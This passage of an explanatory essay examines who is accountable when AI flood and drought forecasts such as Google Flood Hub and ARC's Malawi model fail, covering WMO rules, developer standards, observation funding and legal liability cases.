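These payments need funding. If a policy should pay $8 million in a one-in-five-year drought and the model misses 30% of such droughts, the missed payouts average 0.2 × 0.3 × $8 million = $480,000 a year, about a tenth of Malawi's premium. A country that sets aside this amount each year may not have saved enough by the first miss. Ten countries with similar policies could share a reserve. If their misses were independent, $16 million would cover a year's missed payouts in 98% of years, but the reserve would have to be larger because El Niño can cause drought in several countries at once.

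The 30% is the hardest number to know. GFDRR (2017), a technical note on ARC's model, proposes changing one or more inputs and measuring how much the result changes, and its examples include maize in Malawi. According to ARC, correcting the crop assumption was enough to trigger the payout and raised the estimate of people affected almost a hundredfold. Testing that assumption before the sale would have shown both sides how much the result depended on it.

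## Who answers for a global forecast: developers, national services and aid agencies

Testing the maize assumption before Malawi bought its drought insurance would have been cheap, but it was not clearly anyone's job. Responsibility for checking global flood forecasts is also unclear. A single phone alert may depend on a ministry's old river records, ECMWF's weather forecast, Google's river model and a government agency's warning level. Each organisation can prevent some errors but cannot detect others.

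### What each organisation controls

| Organisation | Controls | Can know about local reliability | Has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner, such as a ministry | Which records leave the country | Whether a gauge moved or broke | For weather stations, to share data under WMO rules |
| Developer (Google) | Model, training data, most warning levels | Scores at similar gauged rivers | Information, without a guarantee |
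| Weather centre (ECMWF) | Weather forecasts that the river model uses | Skill of the weather forecast, not of the flood forecast | Free forecast data for WMO members |
| Platform (also Google) | Who gets an alert, and with what caveats | Who received it, but seldom what happened next | To support official warnings, not replace them |
| National service | Official warnings | Dam releases, observers' readings, past floods | Warnings, under a national mandate |
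| Aid agency | When money goes out | Whether past forecasts matched real damage | To pay when its own trigger is reached |

Google's terms leave much of the checking to users. In a disclaimer quoted by NZ Herald when Flood Hub reached New Zealand in 2023, Google called the predictions a work in progress, "for informational purposes only". It told people not to rely on them alone in an emergency and to also consult sources such as the government and weather services. Google Research's *Using AI to expand global access to reliable flood forecasts* (2024) later presented the forecasts as a tool for anticipatory action by communities, governments and international organisations.

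These two statements are compatible if users have a second source, as New Zealanders do. Their emergency agency responded to Flood Hub's arrival by naming MetService as the official provider of severe weather warnings and local Civil Defence groups as the issuers of flood warnings. The advice to check elsewhere is of little use on rivers that no agency forecasts, where people are most likely to depend on Google.

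Caveats can also disappear when another organisation republishes a forecast. In Myanmar, the UN World Food Programme built Google's forecasts into its own disaster alert system, according to Google comments quoted by NZ Herald. Google's forecast records don't include the reliability flag, so an organisation that reuses them has to fetch it separately and decide whether to show it.

Google's model code is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Nearing and Cohen note. The licence offers no warranty, so a national service that adapts the code has to check the result itself.

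Aid agencies can do some of this checking too, though smaller charities seldom have a data team to do it. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, the comparison for Mali, had six authors, four of whom were affiliated with 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross.

### The single official voice

WMO's member governments have long treated the national service as the one official source of weather warnings. In October 2025 they added a section on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations. WMO (2026) explained in a letter to members the following August that governments must set up and run warning services and designate official providers with clearly defined responsibilities. A country can have more than one provider, as New Zealand does.

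Governments list these providers in a Register of Alerting Authorities, which gives each one a unique identifier. Alerts sent in the Common Alerting Protocol, the standard format that Google can display, include this identifier so that a phone platform can verify who issued them. The regulations recommend this format but do not require it.

The rules bind governments but not companies. In November, WMO (2025) called for cooperation on AI and stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of national services, but the call is a non-binding appeal. National law determines whether a company may send its own flood alerts. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), one aim of the new regulations is to get the services' role written into that law.

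One good reason for the principle is that a warning includes instructions, whereas a forecast gives only a river level. Whoever issues those instructions should know which roads flood first and whether the shelter is open. Another reason is that people may wait if they receive two contradictory instructions. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* assigns the interpretation of uncertainty and local vulnerability to human experts for similar reasons.

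The principle has a drawback when the national service misses a flood. Suppose Google issues 100 flood warnings for a group of rivers, and floods follow 30 of the warnings. The national service also warns before 18 of those 30 floods and in 7 of the 70 cases without a flood.

| National service | Floods | No flood | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also warns | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Does not warn | 12 | 63 | 16% |

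If moving cattle costs a tenth of what it would save, a family should move them whether Google and the national service both warn or only Google does. An evacuation that costs half of what it would save is worthwhile only if both warn. A rule that people should ignore Google whenever the national service has not issued a warning would therefore lead to the right decision about the evacuation but the wrong one about the cattle.

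If the national service doesn't forecast these rivers, its silence doesn't change the 30% chance of a flood. People can't tell this silence from an all-clear unless the service publishes a list of the rivers it covers.

Documented cases of Google and a national service giving opposite flood forecasts are hard to find, perhaps because few organisations keep both forecasts side by side. The closest well-recorded dispute, over Malawi's 2016 drought, involved an African Risk Capacity model that was not AI and did not forecast. Malawian specialists could object formally by refusing to sign its report, whereas Google's global alerts have no such step.

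### WMO's conditions for private forecasts

WMO's network of forecasting centres, the Integrated Processing and Prediction System, distributes forecasts to national services. Companies and universities count as "non-traditional sources" in this system. In a presentation on working with the private sector, WMO (2025) made contributions from these sources conditional on commitments to sustainability and transparency.

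Sustainability matters because a national service may build its procedures around a product that the company later changes or withdraws. Even an improvement can cause problems. If a service set its warning levels using simulations from version 1 of a river model, forecasts from version 2 may exceed those levels more or less often for the same floods.

WMO is also running a pilot study of global river forecasts from public and private sources. It intends to use the study to suggest common formats and methods of verification, and to find out whether national services consider the forecasts useful. WMO planned to present the outcome at the 2026 session of its infrastructure commission, which met in November.

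In a related study, WMO worked with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. Separate results for each country would be much more informative than an average.

WMO generally holds that AI products need rigorous verification before operational use and should complement existing methods. Its Congress also recognised that AI still has considerable difficulty with local extreme weather and hydrological processes. This guidance gives a national service grounds to refuse a private forecast, but it has less effect on a company that sends forecasts straight to the public.

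### What should developers prove before release?

Li and colleagues, who include official flood forecasters from Alberta and Manitoba, argue that developers should meet a higher standard before release. They propose that developers build a model soundly, evaluate it, test it in the setting where people will use it, and only then deploy it, with independent review of these steps. Evaluation should use scores that match the decisions people will make and should test how far the results depend on the developer's choices. Developers should also compare the model with the best one already in use in the region. Where no local model exists, a continental system such as GEOGLOWS could provide a harder comparison than GloFAS alone.

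Li and colleagues call this approach "responsible modelling". A choice that looks technical, such as how to define a hit, affects how much people trust a warning and shifts responsibility between the developer and the user. If a developer advertises "accurate and timely warnings" based on a two-day window, a family on a fast river is harmed when the timing is less precise than the claim suggests. They therefore hold developers responsible for their publicity as well.

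They also argue that if a model performs poorly where measurements exist, nobody has an empirical basis for claiming that it performs well where there are none. This is a sound objection to the claim, but the forecast may still be useful, because even a poor forecast can justify a cheap precaution.

Developers can argue that a free forecast is better than none. This is convincing for a river with no other forecast, provided that people know roughly how often the warnings are right. The argument is weaker if the free forecast draws attention away from a better local one or gives a finance ministry a reason to cut the country's own observation network.

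Google can also cite its openness, since Li and colleagues could re-score the first model only because Google had published its simulations and evaluation code. But their article appeared almost two years after Google's paper, when people in more than 80 countries were already receiving the forecasts. According to Nearing and Cohen, the released code lets others train models with the same architecture and "similar training data". Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot fully inspect the live service or reproduce the exact forecast that a village received.

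Another reply is that better forecasts need more shared data. Nearing and Cohen invite forecasters to add their records to Caravan, an open collection of river data, or to keep control of their records and train the model privately. The Czech service went further and wrote an adapter that runs the model inside Delft-FEWS, a widely used flood forecasting platform. This remedy works for a service with gauges and programmers, but it leaves a country whose service has neither to fix a weakness in the forecast it receives.

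Li and colleagues' standard is hard to apply to an ungauged river because nobody can compare a forecast with local flows before release. Applied strictly, it would remove forecasts from rivers that have no other forecast. A more workable rule would require more evidence as the consequences grow. A developer could show an untested forecast on a map with a clear label, send phone alerts only after tests on similar rivers withheld from training, and support automatic payments only after a check against local floods.

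### Capacity, sovereignty and blame

WMO summed up one of the national services' objections in June 2025, when it said that AI must help small services "rather than jeopardize their activities and undermine their mandate".

A small service may not have enough staff to check a global forecast. Checking takes people who can archive the forecast, match it with local records and calculate scores, and the service may need the same people to issue today's forecast. Lower computing costs help only partly. Nearing and Cohen describe the river model as relatively cheap to train, so for floods the main shortage may be skilled people and usable records.

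Training weather models still requires large computers. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a count of only 32 countries with the large AI data centres needed for robust cloud deployment. They warn that poorer countries may come to depend on models they cannot "audit, control, or adapt". This is the core of the sovereignty argument. A country that cannot adapt a model cannot correct it when it fails to account for a new dam or a local wind, and has to wait for a company with other priorities to fix it.

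Under a recent project, Malawi's forecasters produce their own forecasts with Bris, a Norwegian AI weather model, using ECMWF tools that run locally. They can compare the results with their existing forecasts before deciding whether to use them in warnings. WMO's Congress heard in 2025 that the project had improved forecasts. The local service decides what reaches the public, although it still depends on a foreign model.

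Blame is harder to document. If a Google alert proves false, residents may hold the national service responsible, especially if they don't notice who sent it. If Google issues a warning and the service does not, officials may face criticism even when their silence was reasonable. No survey seems to have measured how often people confuse the two sources. *Invitation to participate in the WMO Consultation on Advancing Equitable Access* (Saulo, 2026) lists AI's effects on authority and trust as a topic for WMO's June 2026 consultation with developing countries' services. The agenda also covered the use of shared weather data in AI systems and the changing roles of public services and companies.

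### Who pays for the measurements?

All these organisations depend on observations that others usually pay for. WMO's Unified Data Policy of 2021 requires governments to exchange a core set of data free of charge and without restrictions, and encourages them to share more. Meteorological Technology International reported that the policy also widened data exchange to fields such as the oceans, the cryosphere and atmospheric composition. AI developers benefit from the free data but have no duty to help pay for it.

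The Global Basic Observing Network (GBON) standard sets the 200-kilometre spacing rule for weather stations and specifies what countries must measure, how often, and how they must share the data. However, the standard does not fund the stations needed to meet it. In October 2024, Chad reported only 3% of the surface observations that GBON requires, according to Eos.

SOFF, the UN fund that helps poorer countries meet the standard, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 and needed another $200 million by the end of 2026. That $200 million would cover about 25 grants the size of Mozambique's, which provides $7.8 million for six new surface stations, upgrades to 15 others and four upper-air stations. SOFF planned to issue a bond to raise money immediately while donors paid over a longer period.

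Other sources of funding have become less secure. 3D-PAWS, a project that has set up more than 250 low-cost weather stations in six African countries, lost a major funder when the US government dissolved the US Agency for International Development in July 2025. The project expects countries to take over the running costs after a few years, which may be difficult for national weather services that could not afford to buy the stations.

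WMO is short of money. WMO (2026) put unpaid contributions to its regular budget at 77.8 million Swiss francs on 31 May, more than half of its combined budget for 2026 and 2027. In June its Executive Council sorted the organisation's work into core tasks, tasks to scale back and tasks to postpone (Saulo, 2026, *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)*). In November the infrastructure commission approved rules for WMO's new data exchange system. WMO (2026) describes the rules as protection against delayed or lost data, but they do not create new measurements.

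Mozaffari and colleagues see strong market demand for AI applications and almost none for collecting the data they depend on. Repnik, SOFF's director, estimates that a new station in a data-poor part of Africa can be up to 20 times as valuable as one added to a European network. Much of that value goes to forecast users elsewhere, which is a good reason for wealthy countries and AI companies to share the cost.

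Even if the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON) were fully funded, flood forecasts would remain largely untested, because the network measures weather rather than river flow. Testing them also requires river gauges, which need separate funding. A developer credited with covering ungauged rivers could reasonably help pay for gauges on a random sample of them.

### Four practical duties

WMO could require the following duties of companies that want to contribute to its forecasting system, and aid agencies could write them into agreements with developers.

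The cheapest accountability measure is to archive every forecast as issued, with its model version, warning level and reliability flag. Google has released forecasts that its newer model made for past dates, which show how the current model would have performed but not what people were told at the time. The archive would need little storage. Ten points on the probability distribution for each of seven days at 250,000 locations come to 17.5 million numbers a day, or about 26 gigabytes a year at four bytes each.

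Developers could then publish scores for each country, along with the number of gauges and floods used to calculate them. Many countries would have no score because their river records are not public. With an archive of the forecasts, a national service could compare them with its own records and publish only the result. Everyone would need to use the same scoring rules, or the dispute over Google's two-day window would recur in each country. ECMWF hosts the plans for a comparison of AI and physical weather models, meant to produce guidance on assessing forecasts, including in regions with few observations.

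After a serious failure, an incident review would establish what each organisation knew and when. An outside reviewer should lead it, in part because the explanations for Malawi's late payout conflict. Aid agencies can also report their own failures publicly, as GiveDirectly did with its misplaced payments in Mozambique. Reviewing only disasters would give a distorted picture, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of ordinary warnings and of floods that came without a warning.

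A local power to suspend alerts is the hardest duty to design. A national service may know that a dam will hold back the water or that a rain gauge is broken, and it should be able to stop a false alert quickly. Countries that host stations of the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, a network of more than 750 weather stations, can halt data collection, which sets a precedent for this power.

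But a service that suspended every alert it disagreed with would also stop correct ones. In the example of 100 Google warnings, it would cancel 63 false alarms and 12 warnings of real floods. A family that moved its cattle after all 75 would spend $1,500 and save $2,400, so on average the family would be worse off without these warnings. A government could also misuse the power to suspend alerts, for instance to hide a risky dam release.

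A suspension should therefore require a specific reason and expire after a day or two unless the service renews it. It could stop phone notifications but leave the forecast on the public map, with a notice naming the agency responsible and giving its reason. The archive should keep the suspended alerts so reviewers can later count how many would have been right.

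## Legal liability when a forecast fails

A family whose cattle drown in a flood that nobody forecast can sue for compensation. The usual claim is negligence, which requires proof of a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a loss, and a causal link between the breach and the loss. All four are hard to prove against a foreign company that gives its forecasts away and states them as probabilities.

### What a claimant must prove

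English courts decide whether a duty of care exists by considering whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two sides were closely enough connected (which lawyers call proximity), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable, according to the law firm Thompsons' *Hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning*. A free forecast can meet this test, but if it doesn't, the family has no contract under which to sue instead. Google also advises against relying on its forecasts alone, which makes it harder to argue that the family was entitled to do so.

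A developer breaches its duty by being careless, and even a careful developer can issue a wrong forecast. A flood after a 10% forecast does not show that the probability was wrong, and an ungauged river has no record against which to check it. The family would do better to challenge the developer's conduct, for instance by showing that it ignored poor results on similar rivers. An accepted professional standard, like the one Li and colleagues propose, would help a court decide what a careful developer does.

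Causation is hard to prove even when the carelessness is obvious. Civil courts generally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Suppose a missed flood drowns the cattle of 1,000 families, and a correct warning would have led 400 of them to move their animals. The error caused 400 of the losses, but the chance that a warning would have saved any particular family's animals is only 40%. A family will probably lose its case unless it has evidence about its own behaviour, such as having moved its cattle after an earlier warning, so all 1,000 claims could fail.

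Courts also compensate people more readily for deaths, injuries and drowned animals than for purely financial losses, such as the income a farmer gives up by sowing late after a mistaken drought forecast. A family with $200 worth of cattle can't pay an expert to examine a neural network, so in practice many families would have to sue together.

### Untested wells in Bangladesh

A British case about drinking water closely parallels a foreign forecaster's silence about missing data. The British Geological Survey tested well water in Bangladesh for several elements, but not arsenic, and published the results. A villager with arsenic poisoning sued the Survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, arguing that the report had led the health authorities to leave his water supply unprotected. According to *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a law journal note, 699 other villagers had suffered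 the same harm.

In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the claim hopeless. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, the court reasoned that the survey had no connection with the drinking water project and that nobody had asked the researchers to check whether the water was safe to drink. It also reasoned that nobody could take the report as a statement that the water was free of arsenic, because the report listed the elements tested and did not mention arsenic. *Poisoned Wells*, which discusses an earlier stage of the case, puts more weight on the researchers' failure to tell the Bangladeshis that the water had not been tested for arsenic.

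If a ministry passed on Google's data feed, a villager would be in much the same position as the claimant. A phone alert connects Google more closely to the villager, because Google chooses the recipients and wants them to act. That connection is weakest when a flood is missed, which is also when the harm is worst. The family has received no alert, and would have to argue that earlier alerts had led it to expect one.

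The judges quoted in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, a case summary, said the villager would also have had to show that the survey was negligent "not to have questioned the current orthodoxy" that arsenic tests were unnecessary. A flood forecaster could hardly use this defence, because developers already know that forecasts are worse on ungauged rivers.

### The broken buoy

In November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Massachusetts to fish on Georges Bank after the US National Weather Service had predicted good weather. A government buoy there had been giving erratic wind readings since September. Officials kept logging the readings but stopped sending them to forecasters. They had planned to replace the buoy, but two possible replacements had broken loose and drifted away.

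The service was still predicting good weather at 11 p.m. on Friday. At 5 a.m. on Saturday it issued its first gale warning, for winds of 30 to 40 knots, which the boats were already experiencing. The wind's direction prevented the boats from turning back. The wind later exceeded 70 knots and the waves reached 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank with the loss of three men, and the *Sea Fever* lost one man overboard.

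In *Brown v. United States* (1985), a federal trial judge in Massachusetts found that the government had negligently failed to maintain a buoy. The ruling covered the deaths of three fishermen. The writer Kohn reports that the award was $1.25 million.

In *Honour Brown, et al., Plaintiffs, Appellees, v. United States of America* (1986), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed the ruling. The judges assumed that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable, but held that the government owed the fishermen no duty. US law bars claims over an agency's "discretionary" functions, even if the agency abuses its discretion. Judge Bailey Aldrich reasoned that these functions include deciding how much to spend on buoys, computers and staff, because otherwise an expert could persuade a court after any failed forecast that the government should have spent more. The court did not decide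 whether a working buoy would have saved the men.

The families' best precedent was a 1955 Supreme Court decision about a lighthouse that had gone dark. The Court held that the government did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take care to keep the light working. Aldrich replied that the government had told sailors about the lighthouse but had never told the fishermen that the buoy was supplying wind data. The fishermen had relied on the forecast, which Aldrich called "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability".

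The families also argued that the government should have announced in its notices to mariners that wind data was missing. The court held that the government's policy of not reporting changes in its data sources was also discretionary, and added that the policy seemed highly reasonable.

A US agency is therefore legally safe if it says nothing about missing data, but it may be liable if it makes a false statement about a particular instrument. This gives agencies an unfortunate incentive not to publish maps of working gauges. An agency that publishes one has to keep it up to date, because a gauge marked as live after it has failed starts to resemble the dark lighthouse.

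The ruling would help Google much less, because the discretionary-function rule protects only the government and Congress does not decide a company's budget. Google could still use the argument that people have no right to expect a particular standard from a forecast.

Aldrich also worried that liability would discourage useful but imperfect services. Another appeal court had held the government liable for marking a danger at sea inadequately. Aldrich thought that, after such a ruling, a coastguard official who could afford only one buoy where three were needed might place none. Similarly, a developer could stop issuing forecasts for the rivers with the least data. Courts could limit this risk by holding developers liable for misleading claims about reliability but not for low forecast skill.

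### Reassurance before an earthquake

The Italian prosecutions over the L'Aquila earthquake concerned reassurances given to the public, not a failure to warn. After a series of small tremors, a government panel of experts met in the city on 31 March 2009. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, then made reassuring statements to the public. Rosen reports in the magazine *Eos* that a wiretap implicated his superior in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm people and in planting the idea that the tremors were releasing energy and making the city safer. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

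In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. The trial judge blamed them for "conscious and uncritical" participation in a media operation, according to Physics World. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. A year later, Italy's Supreme Court upheld the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

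The legal scholar Domenico Notaro explains the difference in a roundtable on the judgment, *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017). Both higher courts accepted that the panel had been substantially right to call the earthquake unpredictable, but they held De Bernardinis liable for what he told the public. The Supreme Court also retreated from an earlier ruling on the 1998 landslides at Sarno, which had required officials to anticipate the most destructive possibility. Notaro welcomes the retreat but doubts that it goes far enough, because Italian courts still let uncertain science define what an official should have foreseen.

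Even after the conviction, some families could not win compensation. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* describes a civil appeal by the families of seven students who had died. They lost on the same question as the 1,000 families in the example above, because the court found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students' behaviour. The court also blamed the students' own "incautious conduct" and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in costs. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti furono incauti* (2024) reports that in a case about another building, where 24 people died, a court in 2022 put 30% of the fault on victims who had not gone outside after the tremors began.

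The acquittals should reassure forecasters who say openly that they don't know, but the conviction is a warning to anyone who presents a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. A national official would come close to doing this by telling a town "no flood is expected" because Google had issued no alert, on a river where Google's forecast was unverified. A map that shows unmeasured rivers in the same green as rivers known to be low also implies that they are safe, whereas leaving them blank does not.

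### Is a forecast a product?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if they took every care, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December.

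Forecasting systems already on the market stay under the old 1985 directive until they are substantially modified. An update counts as a substantial modification if it meets the definition in product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a hazard, increase one or change its nature. Retraining a river model on data from more gauges might not qualify if the developer had planned for it.

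A free service can be covered if the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Google's flood alerts might be covered, even if Google describes them as philanthropy, because it sends them through an app that is part of its business. Open-source model code that a developer publishes outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the code.

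It is harder to say whether the forecast itself is a product. According to the recitals of the European Union's directive, which explain its purpose, software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, but information is not. Google's river model is clearly software, but the forecast "the river will reach 5 metres on Friday" looks like information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line under the old directive in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The reader could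 still bring other claims, such as one based on fault.

Forecasting software produces the forecast, whereas the newspaper only carried the horseradish advice a columnist had written. This difference weakens the argument a developer could make that its app is also just a medium for advice. The directive also covers products whose purpose is to prevent damage, and in the recitals the Council of the European Union gives the example of a smoke alarm, which only supplies information. Traffic data can also count as a component of the navigation system that uses them.

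| Form of the forecast | Closest comparison | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| App that sounds a flood alert | Smoke alarm | Good argument that it is a product |
| Live forecast that controls a floodgate | Traffic data in a navigation system | Component, if the gate's manufacturer built it in or approved it |
| River levels on a public map | Newspaper column | Probably information |
| Weekly bulletin written by a forecaster | Newspaper column | Almost certainly information |

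These are predictions, since the new rules did not yet apply in early December 2026. If courts rule as predicted, a forecast's legal status would depend on how it reaches people, so the same river model could be treated as a product on a phone but only as information on a website.

### Defects, disclaimers and proof

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A long record of misses might prove a defect, but one missed flood hardly would, because nobody can expect a forecast a week ahead to catch every flood. Google's first model missed two-thirds of 10-year floods by Google's own scoring rules. A smoke alarm that missed two-thirds of fires would surely be defective, although detecting smoke is much easier than predicting a river. How a product is presented also affects what people can expect, so Google's promise of reliable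 forecasts in regions that had lacked data could count against it.

An honest label would lower those expectations, but it would not excuse a product that is still defective. Contract terms cannot exclude liability to the injured person either. Google's statement that its forecasts are for information only would therefore protect it much less under this directive than in an ordinary negligence claim.

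A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. On an ungauged river, it could argue that no data existed to reveal the error. This defence should fail if tests on similar rivers withheld from training had shown the same fault. It should probably also fail if a temporary gauge would have exposed the problem, because the rule concerns what science made it possible to discover, even if the developer chose not to measure it.

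Claimants could also get evidence more easily. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds, including new documents compiled from existing records. A family could ask for the archived forecasts for its river and the model's scores on similar rivers. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such complexity. The 1,000 families might still lose, because a 40% chance probably does not count as likely.

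People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury and damage to property, but not for purely financial losses or for property used only for professional purposes. A household's cow would probably qualify if the family drinks its milk, but a commercial herd would not. Neither a charity that paid the wrong villages nor a government in Malawi's position after its drought insurance failed to pay could claim.

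The EU's AI Act could help claimants because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed to be defective. However, the act's strictest safety duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses does not name flood or weather forecasting. A forecast that helps run a water supply could count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but a public flood map normally would not. Most people harmed by a bad forecast would therefore have to prove the defect in some other way.

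### Claims from outside the EU

The directive gives rights to "any natural person", with no requirement to live in the EU, so its wording covers a Nigerian farmer harmed by an app that is also on the European market. However, European courts usually decide such claims under the law of the country where the damage happened or where the victim lives. A court in Dublin or Berlin would probably apply Nigerian law to a claim over a flood in Nigeria, so the directive will mostly help people in Europe, where rivers are best measured.

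It can also be difficult to find a court with jurisdiction. *XXX. European Union*, a digest of case law, reports a ruling on investors who had relied on misleading information available worldwide. The EU's highest court held that a financial loss in a Dutch investment account did not, by itself, give Dutch courts jurisdiction. This ruling is a bigger obstacle for someone who lost only money than for someone whose herd drowned, because a drowned herd is physical damage in a definite place.

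Courts in India, Kenya and Nigeria apply a law of negligence inherited from England. They may follow the Bangladeshi well case but do not have to, and they could decide that a company that sends alerts directly to residents owes them a duty. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes services provided free of charge, so someone who relied on a free alert there would probably have to sue in negligence. A claimant who won might still not be paid if the company had no assets in the country and a foreign court refused to enforce the judgment.

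Public bodies further up the forecasting chain are even harder to sue. Treaties usually give intergovernmental organisations such as ECMWF immunity from national courts. NOAA and NASA have the same protection that defeated the claim by the fishermen's families, and the US statute that provides it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. States are generally immune from suits in each other's courts over acts of government.

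A claimant may therefore find the local national service the easiest defendant to reach, although it had no control over the global model. Local law may protect the service too, but the L'Aquila case shows that individual officials can still face criminal trial. An official who repeats a global forecast has good reason to ask how it was tested on local rivers, and to tell the public if nobody has tested it there.
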